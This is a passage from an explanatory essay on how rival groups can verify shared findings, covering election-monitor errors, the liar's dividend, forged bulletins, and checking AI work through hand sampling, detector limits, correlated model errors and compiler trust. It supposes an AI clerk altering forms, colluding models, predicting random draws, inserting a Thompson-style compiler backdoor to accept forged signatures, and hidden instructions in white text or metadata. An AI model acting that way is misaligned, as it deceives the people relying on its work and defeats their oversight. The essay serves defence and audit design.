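An internal audit found the error, but only after publication. *Results of parallel vote tabulation* (2020), published by EPDE, a network of European election monitors, describes the audit as a standard procedure with four stages, which covered the observers' data, later changes to the tally sheets, the margins of error and the records of how voting went. WFD warns monitors against releasing projections before they finish essential statistical checks. In this case, adding up the shares might have been enough to reveal the error, because shares calculated with invalid ballots in the total add up to about 96%, not 100%.

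NDI, which had helped with the PVT and the audit, said that the error would not have changed the number of seats and praised ISFED's transparency. The damage still spread to a finding that the formula did not affect. On 14 December, Georgian Dream demanded a list of the 8% of polling stations where ISFED had reported mismatched figures, according to Kochiashvili (2020). A later ISFED review, published by EPDE, confirmed many discrepancies. ISFED's director had resigned by Christmas.

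The opposition kept protesting after the correction. Its supporters had other complaints about the election, including the mismatched tally sheets, so the continued protests don't show that they ignored the new figures.

### What monitors' reports do to protests

Losing parties often allege fraud whether or not it happened, so voters learn very little from the allegation. Hyde and Marinov (2014), in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argue that this also discourages leaders from running clean elections, since they will be accused anyway. A reputable international monitor can change both sides' calculations, because its criticism helps citizens coordinate against a stolen election and its approval discredits "sore loser" protests after a fair one.

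An invented example shows how one source can both raise and lower a voter's estimate of the chance of fraud. Suppose half of all elections are fraudulent and the loser always alleges fraud. After the allegation, the voter's estimate should still be 50%. Now add a monitor that criticises 80% of fraudulent elections and 10% of clean ones, and approves the rest. The estimate should rise to 89% (0.40 / 0.45) if the monitor criticises the election and fall to 18% (0.10 / 0.55) if it approves.

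Hyde and Marinov find that protests after elections are more likely and last longer when international observers have issued negative reports. This fits their argument but doesn't prove it, since observers criticise the worst elections, and people may protest against those because of what they saw themselves. Random assignment, as in the Afghan experiment with letters to polling centres, would separate the two explanations, but researchers can't assign observers' verdicts at random.

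The political scientist Andrew Little (2012), in *Elections, Fraud, and Election Monitoring in the Shadow of Revolution*, gives a reason to expect less from monitoring. In his model, an election is a public signal of how many people oppose the regime. Fraud distorts the signal, but citizens expect this and allow for it. If everyone assumes that the ruler adds 10 points, they infer from an announced 60% that she won 50%. If she stopped cheating and announced 50%, they would infer 40%. So she keeps cheating even though it gains her nothing on average, and protests are, on average, as large and as likely to succeed as they would be if fraud were impossible.

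Monitoring still matters in Little's model, but it benefits the ruler. Monitors make fraud harder, which limits how much she can commit. If citizens now expect her to inflate her result by only two points, she can announce 52% and they will still conclude that she won 50%. Some rulers may therefore hold elections that they would not have held without monitors.

Both accounts could be right. Little's result concerns the average size of protests, and monitors could leave that average unchanged while shifting protests from fair elections to stolen ones. His result also depends on citizens knowing roughly how much fraud to expect. When they are unsure, a public report of serious fraud gives them new information and a reason to protest.

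Users of a new AI service have little experience to help them predict its distortions. If the service overcharges only some buyers, they also can't correct for this by subtracting the same amount from every quote. If the union assumes that every quote is 15% too high and the employers take quotes at face value, they will disagree even more. Blanket suspicion also hurts an honest operator, so it has the same reason as Little's ruler to welcome a check that everybody can see.

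### Calling a true finding fake

The operator may also claim that an accurate bulletin is fake. Widespread awareness of fakes makes this lie more believable, and researchers call the resulting benefit to the liar the **liar's dividend**.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured this benefit in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement, written by the researchers, in which he falsely dismissed the report as fake. One version of the statement stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

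| How participants learned of the scandal | Gain from "nobody can tell what is true" | Gain from blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments combined | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.21 standard deviations |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Video, November 2022 | No clear gain | 0.14 standard deviations |

The false denials raised support for the politician compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support him, while 32% to 34% of those who saw one of the two false denials said the same.

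The lies raised the politician's support in both parties. When he blamed his opponents for a written report, support rose by 0.28 standard deviations in his own party and by 0.17 in the other. It is less clear whether people believed him, because the results depended on how the question was worded. The most direct version was whether the politician had really said the words, and 44% agreed after no response, compared with 35% or 36% after a denial.

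In the remaining experiment, calling the story fake produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology. Calling it fake also produced slightly more support than a plain denial, but that difference could have been due to chance. The dividend may therefore come as much from denial, which liars have always used, as from modern worries about fakes.

These were single statements about politicians who no longer held office, and the researchers measured the response immediately. The video results also date from before convincing AI video became widely available, so they probably overstate how well a recording would resist such a claim today. A coalition should still publish recordings of its test purchases with the written bulletin, and have observers from rival groups vouch for them.

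In another experiment, the same researchers found that fact-checking could eliminate the liar's gain. They also cite the political scientist Alexander Coppock, who found that persuasive information moves members of different groups in the same direction and by similar amounts. If that holds for corrections, the same correction could move both the union and the employers, even if they started far apart. But Coppock's finding also covers false information, so a forged correction might persuade both groups too.

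Critics can also attack the method. After Sierra Leone's 2023 election, commentators claimed a parallel count by National Elections Watch, a coalition of hundreds of local organisations, had not met NDI's standards. NDI replied that the count had used accepted statistical principles and the same method as in 2018, when nobody objected. It also said the observers faced harassment and personal attacks. NDI had given the group technical help, so it was partly defending its own work. It joined other observers in asking the electoral commission to publish results for each polling station, which would have let people on either side check for themselves.

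A coalition can prepare for such attacks by asking an expert not involved in the test to review the method beforehand and publish her opinion before the result is released. Brothers and colleagues also advise monitors to follow media coverage after a release and keep explaining their findings, especially where official information is lacking. The coalition should name people from at least two rival groups to do this for several weeks.

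### Withdrawing a mistake without losing the members

ISFED took almost six weeks to correct its first estimate, and in that time opposition parties built a case on the wrong number. A coalition that finds an error has to warn people before it knows the right answer, and has to convince the members who acted on the mistake that nobody meant to deceive them. The following procedure assumes that an ordinary finding needs signatures from three of the five groups.

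1. A member who suspects an error tells all the others the same day and shows them the calculation.

2. Within 24 hours, the coalition publishes a notice that the figure is under review. The notice identifies the doubtful number and lists the findings that don't depend on it. Two signatures are enough, because a needless review usually costs less than a false figure left standing. The notice lapses after five days unless a third group signs, so that two captured members cannot suspend a sound finding indefinitely.

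3. While the notice is in force, members take no new steps based on the figure. They pause any that they can still reverse.

4. Two teams from rival groups recalculate the result separately from the saved records.

5. The coalition publishes the correction through the same channels as the original, at an hour announced in advance. It puts the old and new figures side by side, explains the cause and says whether the new figure still meets the agreed threshold for action. The original stays online, marked as withdrawn, and the correction includes its hash so that readers know exactly which text it replaces.

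6. The group that the mistake favoured presents the correction. If the bulletin exaggerated the overcharging, the union should say so, because nobody will suspect it of inventing an error that weakens its own case.

7. People who did not make the calculation investigate the cause and publish their findings. ISFED's board set up a commission the day after the correction. In nine days it interviewed the director, the staff involved and an NDI expert who had worked on the count.

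If the corrected figure falls below the threshold, members should undo what they can, even if they still dislike the operator. If a coalition keeps its boycott after losing the evidence for it, its next bulletin will persuade only people who already agree.

### Answering a forged bulletin

A one-line retraction forged in the coalition's name and sent an hour before the members vote on a boycott might be enough to sway the vote, so a forger doesn't have to produce a convincing investigation. The members can make such a forgery much less useful by agreeing to wait 24 hours after any bulletin or retraction before taking an irreversible step.

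To make forgeries easy to recognise, the coalition should also number its bulletins, enter each one in an append-only log before release, and tell the public that anything missing from the log is not its work. If an unsigned "Bulletin 13" appears, any member can answer immediately that the latest bulletin is number 12 and read out its hash. The others then confirm this on their own channels within an hour. Waiting for a joint statement from all five members would leave the forgery unanswered for most of the day.

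A forged bulletin with a valid signature is more serious, because it means that someone has stolen enough of the signing key or persuaded enough members to cooperate. Another signature from the same key can't prove which bulletins are genuine. Representatives of all five groups should appear together, in person or on live radio, and say which bulletins they recognise. They then replace the key and publish the new public key in print. Earlier bulletins remain reliable if newspapers printed their hashes before the theft.

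The coalition may be tempted to call a genuine bulletin a forgery once it becomes embarrassing. The log and the printed hashes should prevent this. If a bulletin appears in both and three groups signed it at the time, the coalition has to treat it as genuine unless it can produce evidence that signing keys were stolen. If the bulletin was wrong, the coalition has to correct it openly.

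## When the checking is done by AI

The five groups could do all this work by hand, but AI would be much faster. Suppose their members send in 10,000 paper forms, each recording a pair of quotes from the purchasing service, one to a union and one to an employer. An AI system could read them all in an afternoon. It could also do several of the coalition's other jobs, but its mistakes or lies in any of them could get into the findings.

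| Task given to AI | What an error could do | What people can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Reading forms | Put false figures in the total | The paper |
| Detecting fakes | Discredit real evidence or admit a forgery | The original file; other witnesses |
| Writing the software that checks signatures and logs | Accept a bad signature or an altered log | Files with known faults; a program written separately |
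| Judging evaluations | Count failures as passes | A random sample of transcripts |
| Drafting fact-checks | Spread a false verdict as a correction | The sources it cites |
| Summarising findings | Give each reader a different account | The bulletin |

AI summaries often contain errors. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 of AI assistants' answers about the news. The EBU and BBC report that 45% had at least one significant problem, most often with sources.

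### Asking a chatbot whether a post is true

Users of the social network X often ask its AI assistant, Grok, whether a post is true, and Grok usually replies in public within seconds. *@Grok Is This True?* counts 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. When both assistants rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other called it false.

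On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. But the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so some of the disagreement comes from hard questions rather than AI errors. In a later version of the study, Grok-3 did almost as well as the fact-checkers, at 57.9% against 59.3% (Wack and Warren 2026, *Fact-check?*).

A more basic problem is that divided groups usually can't check these answers. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. A union member who receives an answer without a source or link has nothing to show the employers except the answer itself.

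The employers may not accept a fact-check from Grok anyway. Americans who asked Grok to check facts were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. In a survey experiment, fact-checks by either assistant made people's beliefs more accurate, but Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok.

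Grok has also made errors on widely seen material. In June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport had more than 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) lists it among the cases Grok got wrong.

### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes is X's system for adding corrections to posts. Volunteers write short notes and rate each other's, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. AI programs also began writing notes in September 2025, but people still rate them.

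AI programs soon wrote about half of the Community Notes that readers see on X. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% by itself in June. Miller, Baxter and colleagues work for SpaceXAI, which released the program.

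Raters tend to favour AI-written Community Notes over human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined seven months of data up to March 2026. Among notes that received a final verdict, 88.8% of AI notes were rated helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months. Raters on the left, right and centre all scored its notes higher than human notes, though the margin was smallest on the right. Raters who criticised a note were more likely to call it unnecessary if it was written by AI (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

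A note that raters find helpful may still be wrong. In Li and Bakker's data, critical raters marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0% and 22.6%). *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of health misinformation, re-examined notes that raters had found helpful, using an AI-assisted method that disputed the correctness of 14% of them. Two experts then reviewed the disputed cases. The study suggests that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour, which is worrying because AI programs write fluently whether or not they are right.

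The notes and the chatbot also depend on each other. Grok refers to Community Notes when it checks facts, according to research that NPR (2025) reported. The Community Writer drafts its notes with versions of Grok, and Li and Bakker's program used Grok to gather evidence. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of the human notes cited Grok's account. A reader who sees Grok and a note agree may therefore be mistaking one check for two.

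### Detectors that flag real photographs

AI detectors look for traces in a file that suggest a machine generated it. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate if the image generator is known and nobody has tried to fool the detectors. Several independent tests in 2026 found much worse results under realistic conditions.

*LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested twelve detectors and found that only five did better than chance on images from modern generators. When the researchers adjusted those five to catch such images, the detectors also flagged between 39% and 63% of real smartphone photographs. If the coalition receives 1,000 photographs of which 50 are fake, a detector that flags 39% of real ones will raise about 370 false alarms. Even if it caught every fake, about seven out of eight flagged photographs would be genuine. Most of the test photographs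 came from phones made before 2018. Newer phones process their photographs more heavily, which may make the results even harder to tell from generated images.

Detecting fake video is no easier. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven conventional detectors at a setting that flagged 5% of real videos. On average they caught 4.6% of the fakes, so flagging 5% of videos at random would have worked as well. False alarm rates also vary with the source of the footage. In *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026), every detection method set to flag 5% of real clips in one collection flagged at least 15% of those in another. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) found that ordinary smartphone camera effects raised one detector's false alarm rate by 39 percentage points.

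Some commercial tools may do better. In 2026, NewsGuard tested five of them on 15 authentic images. Two made no mistakes, while the worst labeled six of the images AI-generated. But a perfect score on 15 images proves little, because a tool that wrongly flags 18% of authentic images would still pass all 15 about one time in twenty (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Young and colleagues point out that a better detector can do more harm when it fails, because people trust it more. An attacker can also exploit a detector that works perfectly. He uses an AI tool to make a similar picture from a real photograph, then shows that the detector correctly identifies the copy as synthetic. People who don't compare the two pictures may then dismiss the original. In *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) discuss a supposed heatmap analysis of a photograph taken in Iran.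 A heatmap can look like scientific proof to someone who doesn't know how a detector works.

A coalition can use detectors to decide which files to investigate first. It shouldn't accept or reject evidence based on a detector's score if it can trace the file to a signed original or find another witness.

### Why a second AI is a weak second opinion

One remedy would be to ask several AI systems and accept the majority answer. If three systems each made mistakes on 10% of forms, independently of one another, at least two would be wrong on only 2.8% of them (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). This calculation doesn't apply if the systems tend to make the same mistakes, such as reading the same smudged 3 as an 8. Engineers call it a **common-mode failure** when several checks fail together because they share a part, a supplier or a model.

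Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

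Using models from different companies reduces shared errors only a little. With other features held constant, two models from the same company agreed on errors about two percentage points more often on one set of questions and seven points more often on the other. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so the coalition can't expect better models to solve the problem.

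*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on only about 0.4% of questions. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote didn't always select it.

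Some of the measured agreement between models comes from flawed test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found that the models sometimes agreed because the test was flawed. Flawed questions don't explain why the Colombian vote did worse than the best model, since both were scored against the same answer key.

Shared errors also affect evaluations in which one AI marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. If the coalition uses an AI judge, it should have people mark some of the same answers to measure the judge's errors for each system being tested.

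### Does every check on an AI need another AI?

A sceptic could go further and make a regress argument that no coalition can verify anything once AI does most of the work. People can't read everything an AI produces, so they need a second AI to check it. They can't read all of the second AI's work either, so they need a third, and so on. Wherever they stop, they are trusting an AI that nobody has checked. If the models also share errors or collude, adding another may achieve nothing.

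In their own study, Wack and Warren had another model, Claude, classify the answers Grok had given people as true, false, mixed or declined. Two people then sorted 100 randomly drawn answers themselves, and each agreed with Claude on 74% of them. They disagreed mostly because Claude called more answers mixed. When a person and Claude both chose "true" or "false", they agreed at least 96% of the time.

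The regress ended there, because people could read a random sample and estimate how often Claude was wrong about what Grok had said. This check didn't test whether Grok was right. The researchers used Perplexity for that, and among the posts it could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This agreement is much weaker evidence than the human check, because models often share errors.

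Physical evidence can also stop the regress. If an AI reports that the wholesaler charged £80, somebody can visit the shop, buy the item and keep the receipt. The AI may have suggested where to look, but they can now check the price without relying on its honesty.

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes a while by hand. Once an AI answers 83 and 97, anyone can check by multiplying them in a minute, even if they distrust the AI. Inclusion proofs for logs work similarly. A short program can check 20 hashes without being able to build or search a log of a million entries.

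Formal proofs extend this to much harder problems. The AI writes out every step of a mathematical argument in a precise language, and a small program checks that each step follows a fixed set of rules. The checker may be unable to discover the proof, but it will reject an invalid step no matter how clever the author is. People still have to read the statement the AI proved. A valid proof that the log software "never loses an entry while running" would not be much use if the software loses entries whenever it restarts.

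Not every claim has one of these ways out:

- **A hidden ability.** No number of failed tests can rule it out.
- **A motive.** If the pricing model charges unions more, the receipts will show the difference but may leave the reason unclear.
- **One rare event in a huge record.** A random sample of 299 entries from a log of a million has a 0.03% chance of including the only false one.
- **A recording with no other trace.** If nobody else was present and no device signed the file, people may have only a detector's opinion.

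The sceptic is largely right about these claims. The coalition can publish the conclusions of several AI systems, but it should label the claims unproven and not base irreversible decisions on them.

### Recounting an AI clerk's work by hand

The 10,000 forms are a better case for human checking, because they exist on paper and anyone can read one. The groups don't need to read them all. If the AI has altered 1% of the forms, each form drawn at random has a 0.99 chance of being unaltered. The chance that 299 forms are all unaltered is

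0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

The readers have a 95% chance of drawing at least one altered form. Two people who spend a minute on each form would finish in about five hours.

As with a sample of polling stations, this holds only if the AI can't know beforehand which forms people will read, so those forms must be chosen after the AI has finished its work. Doubts about whether the sample could be known beforehand also weakened Venezuela's 2004 audit.

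1. Members of rival groups count the paper forms, number them from 0000 to 9999 and seal the boxes.

2. The AI produces its reading of every form in one file. Each group saves the file's hash, so that nobody can change an answer later.

3. Only then do the groups make the draw. In front of each other, their representatives roll four ten-sided dice to get a form number, and repeat this until they have 299 different numbers. A random number generator on the AI's own computer wouldn't do, because the AI might predict or control it.

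4. For each number, two people from rival groups take out the paper form and write down the prices without seeing the AI's answer. They then compare the three readings.

The readers must use the paper forms, not scans that the AI supplies. When forms arrive as files, a person should view each one as its sender would see it. Bicakci warns that grant applicants could hide instructions to an AI evaluator in white text or in a file's metadata. An invoice could likewise hide an instruction to record a different price. In Bicakci's design, the software removes suspicious text before it reaches the AI but reports the change, so that an auditor can see what happened.

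The right sample size depends on how many alterations would change the decision. The groups' threshold for cancelling their contracts is still 20%. If the AI reports 12%, it would have had to alter at least 8% of the forms to hide a true result of 20%. If it reports 19%, altering 1% would have been enough.

| Overcharging rate the AI reports | Smallest share it must have altered to hide 20% | Forms to draw for a 95% chance of finding one | Time for one pair of readers |
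|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8% | 36 | Under 1 hour |
| 15% | 5% | 59 | 1 hour |
| 19% | 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 19.9% | 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours |

These figures assume a very large collection, so the exact numbers for 10,000 forms are slightly lower (about 2,600 in the last row). When a result is that close, it may be simpler to read all 10,000 forms, which ten pairs could do in about 17 hours.

Finding an error doesn't prove that the AI was dishonest. If it misreads 0.5% of forms by accident, a sample of 299 has a 78% chance of containing at least one mistake. The groups should decide beforehand what to do when they find an error. They could draw another 299 forms, and count every form by hand if the errors mostly favour one side or are frequent enough to affect the 20% threshold.

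The method also works for an AI that reads evaluation transcripts or sorts complaints, although each item takes longer. Somebody has to keep the originals, and an ordinary reader has to be able to answer the question.

### Trusting the software that does the checking

Anyone who checks a signature or a log has to trust the program that does the checking. If an AI wrote the program, a careful programmer can read its **source code**, the instructions in the form people write them. But before the computer can run the program, another program, a **compiler**, translates the source code into machine code, which hardly anyone can read.

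In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler with two hidden tricks. When it translates the program that checks passwords, it makes that program accept a secret password. When it translates a new copy of the compiler, it adds both tricks to the copy. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but every new compiler they make with the old one will still contain both tricks.

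An AI with access to the compiler could do the same to the coalition's signature checker. People could approve every line of the checker's source code and still run a program that accepts the AI's forged signatures.

**Reproducible builds** solve part of this problem. The programmers remove anything that makes the result vary, such as the time of day, so that the same source code always produces identical machine code. The union and the employers each compile the program on their own computers and compare the hashes. If someone tampered with one side's copy, the hashes differ. This assumes that both sides used the same source and settings and that at least one of them has a clean computer. The comparison won't expose Thompson's compiler if both sides use it, because the compiler will add the same trick to both copies.

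David Wheeler, a computer security researcher, developed a test for that case, called **diverse double-compiling**, and described it in full in his 2009 dissertation. The test requires the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler from elsewhere.

1. Use the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The result is a new compiler that should behave as the source code says, although its machine code will look different from the suspect's.

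2. Use this new compiler to translate the same source code again.

3. Use the suspect compiler to translate its own source code, and compare the result with that of step 2.

The compilers in steps 2 and 3 are both supposed to follow the same source code, so they should give identical results. If the suspect compiler has been adding a hidden trick, only its result will contain it.

The second compiler can have faults, but it mustn't contain a trick that produces the same false result. The test also assumes that compiling the same code twice gives the same output, and that the groups can trust the computers they run it on. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code. Somebody still has to read that source code, because Wheeler's method can't detect a trick written there.

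If one AI company's coding tool had written both compilers, the groups couldn't safely assume that the two were independent. A better second compiler would be one published before such tools existed, from a copy kept offline. The coalition can also limit how much code it has to trust, because a program that only checks hashes and inclusion proofs can be short enough for one person to read in a day. Programmers from two rival groups could each write such a program without AI, then test both on the same valid and deliberately faulty files.

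### Speed and coverage against skill and dependence

People who favour AI fact-checkers mostly point to the volume of false claims. Li and Bakker argue that volunteers can't keep up with it and that AI can increase the number of notes without making them worse. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer was the first to propose a note on 60% of the posts where it competed with other writers. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI, so many of them might have gone uncorrected without it. The R Street Institute estimates that raters had to supply 304 ratings for each AI note that X displayed and 908 for each human one, because more of the human notes failed.

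These are good reasons to let AI write drafts, but weaker reasons to let it decide which notes appear. Community Notes leaves that decision to people.

The worry about lost skill is older than chatbots. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to take over when something goes wrong, but deprives them of the practice they need to do it well. Li and Bakker likewise ask whether people will go on writing and rating notes as AI takes a larger share. They did up to March 2026, and R Street Institute found that human writers still produced about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month. That shows they hadn't lost interest, but not whether they could still investigate a difficult claim without asking Grok.

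Indicator objects that a tiny group of operators now holds power over the notes, and that their programs choose topics and languages in ways that reflect biases in how they were set up. The Community Writer's code is public, so outsiders can inspect it more easily, but the program relies on Grok, and a change to Grok could affect half of the visible notes at once. A coalition investigating an AI company would be in an even worse position if its readers, detectors and summaries all ran on that company's models.

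To keep the speed of AI but limit the damage, the coalition can let AI flag suspicious-looking forms and have people confirm each one before it enters a finding. It can also use different suppliers for different tasks, so that losing one tool doesn't stop all the work.

### Skills to keep and rehearse

Each group should have at least two people who can do the following without AI, so that illness or one resignation doesn't leave it dependent on a rival:

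- read original forms, add up the results and draw a random sample with dice;
- follow the written instructions for a paired test purchase and save the quotes;
- trace a claim to its source by telephoning or visiting the people involved;
- compile the signature checker, compare its hash with another group's and make sure that it rejects a file with a known fault;
- write a bulletin, sign it and read its hash aloud on the radio.

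Some of these tasks need an ordinary computer, and the groups should keep one that has never run an AI tool or connected to the internet.

The groups should rehearse this once a year, using a real past finding and with every AI service switched off. Before the rehearsal, an outsider can secretly change some of the recorded prices in a copy of the AI's file and note which forms they affect. If the readers notice nine out of ten of the changes in the forms they draw, the coalition will need 332 forms instead of 299 for the same 95% chance of catching an alteration to 1% of the forms (1 − 0.991³³² ≈ 0.95). If they notice only half, it will need 598, and the readers need more practice before anyone relies on their recount.
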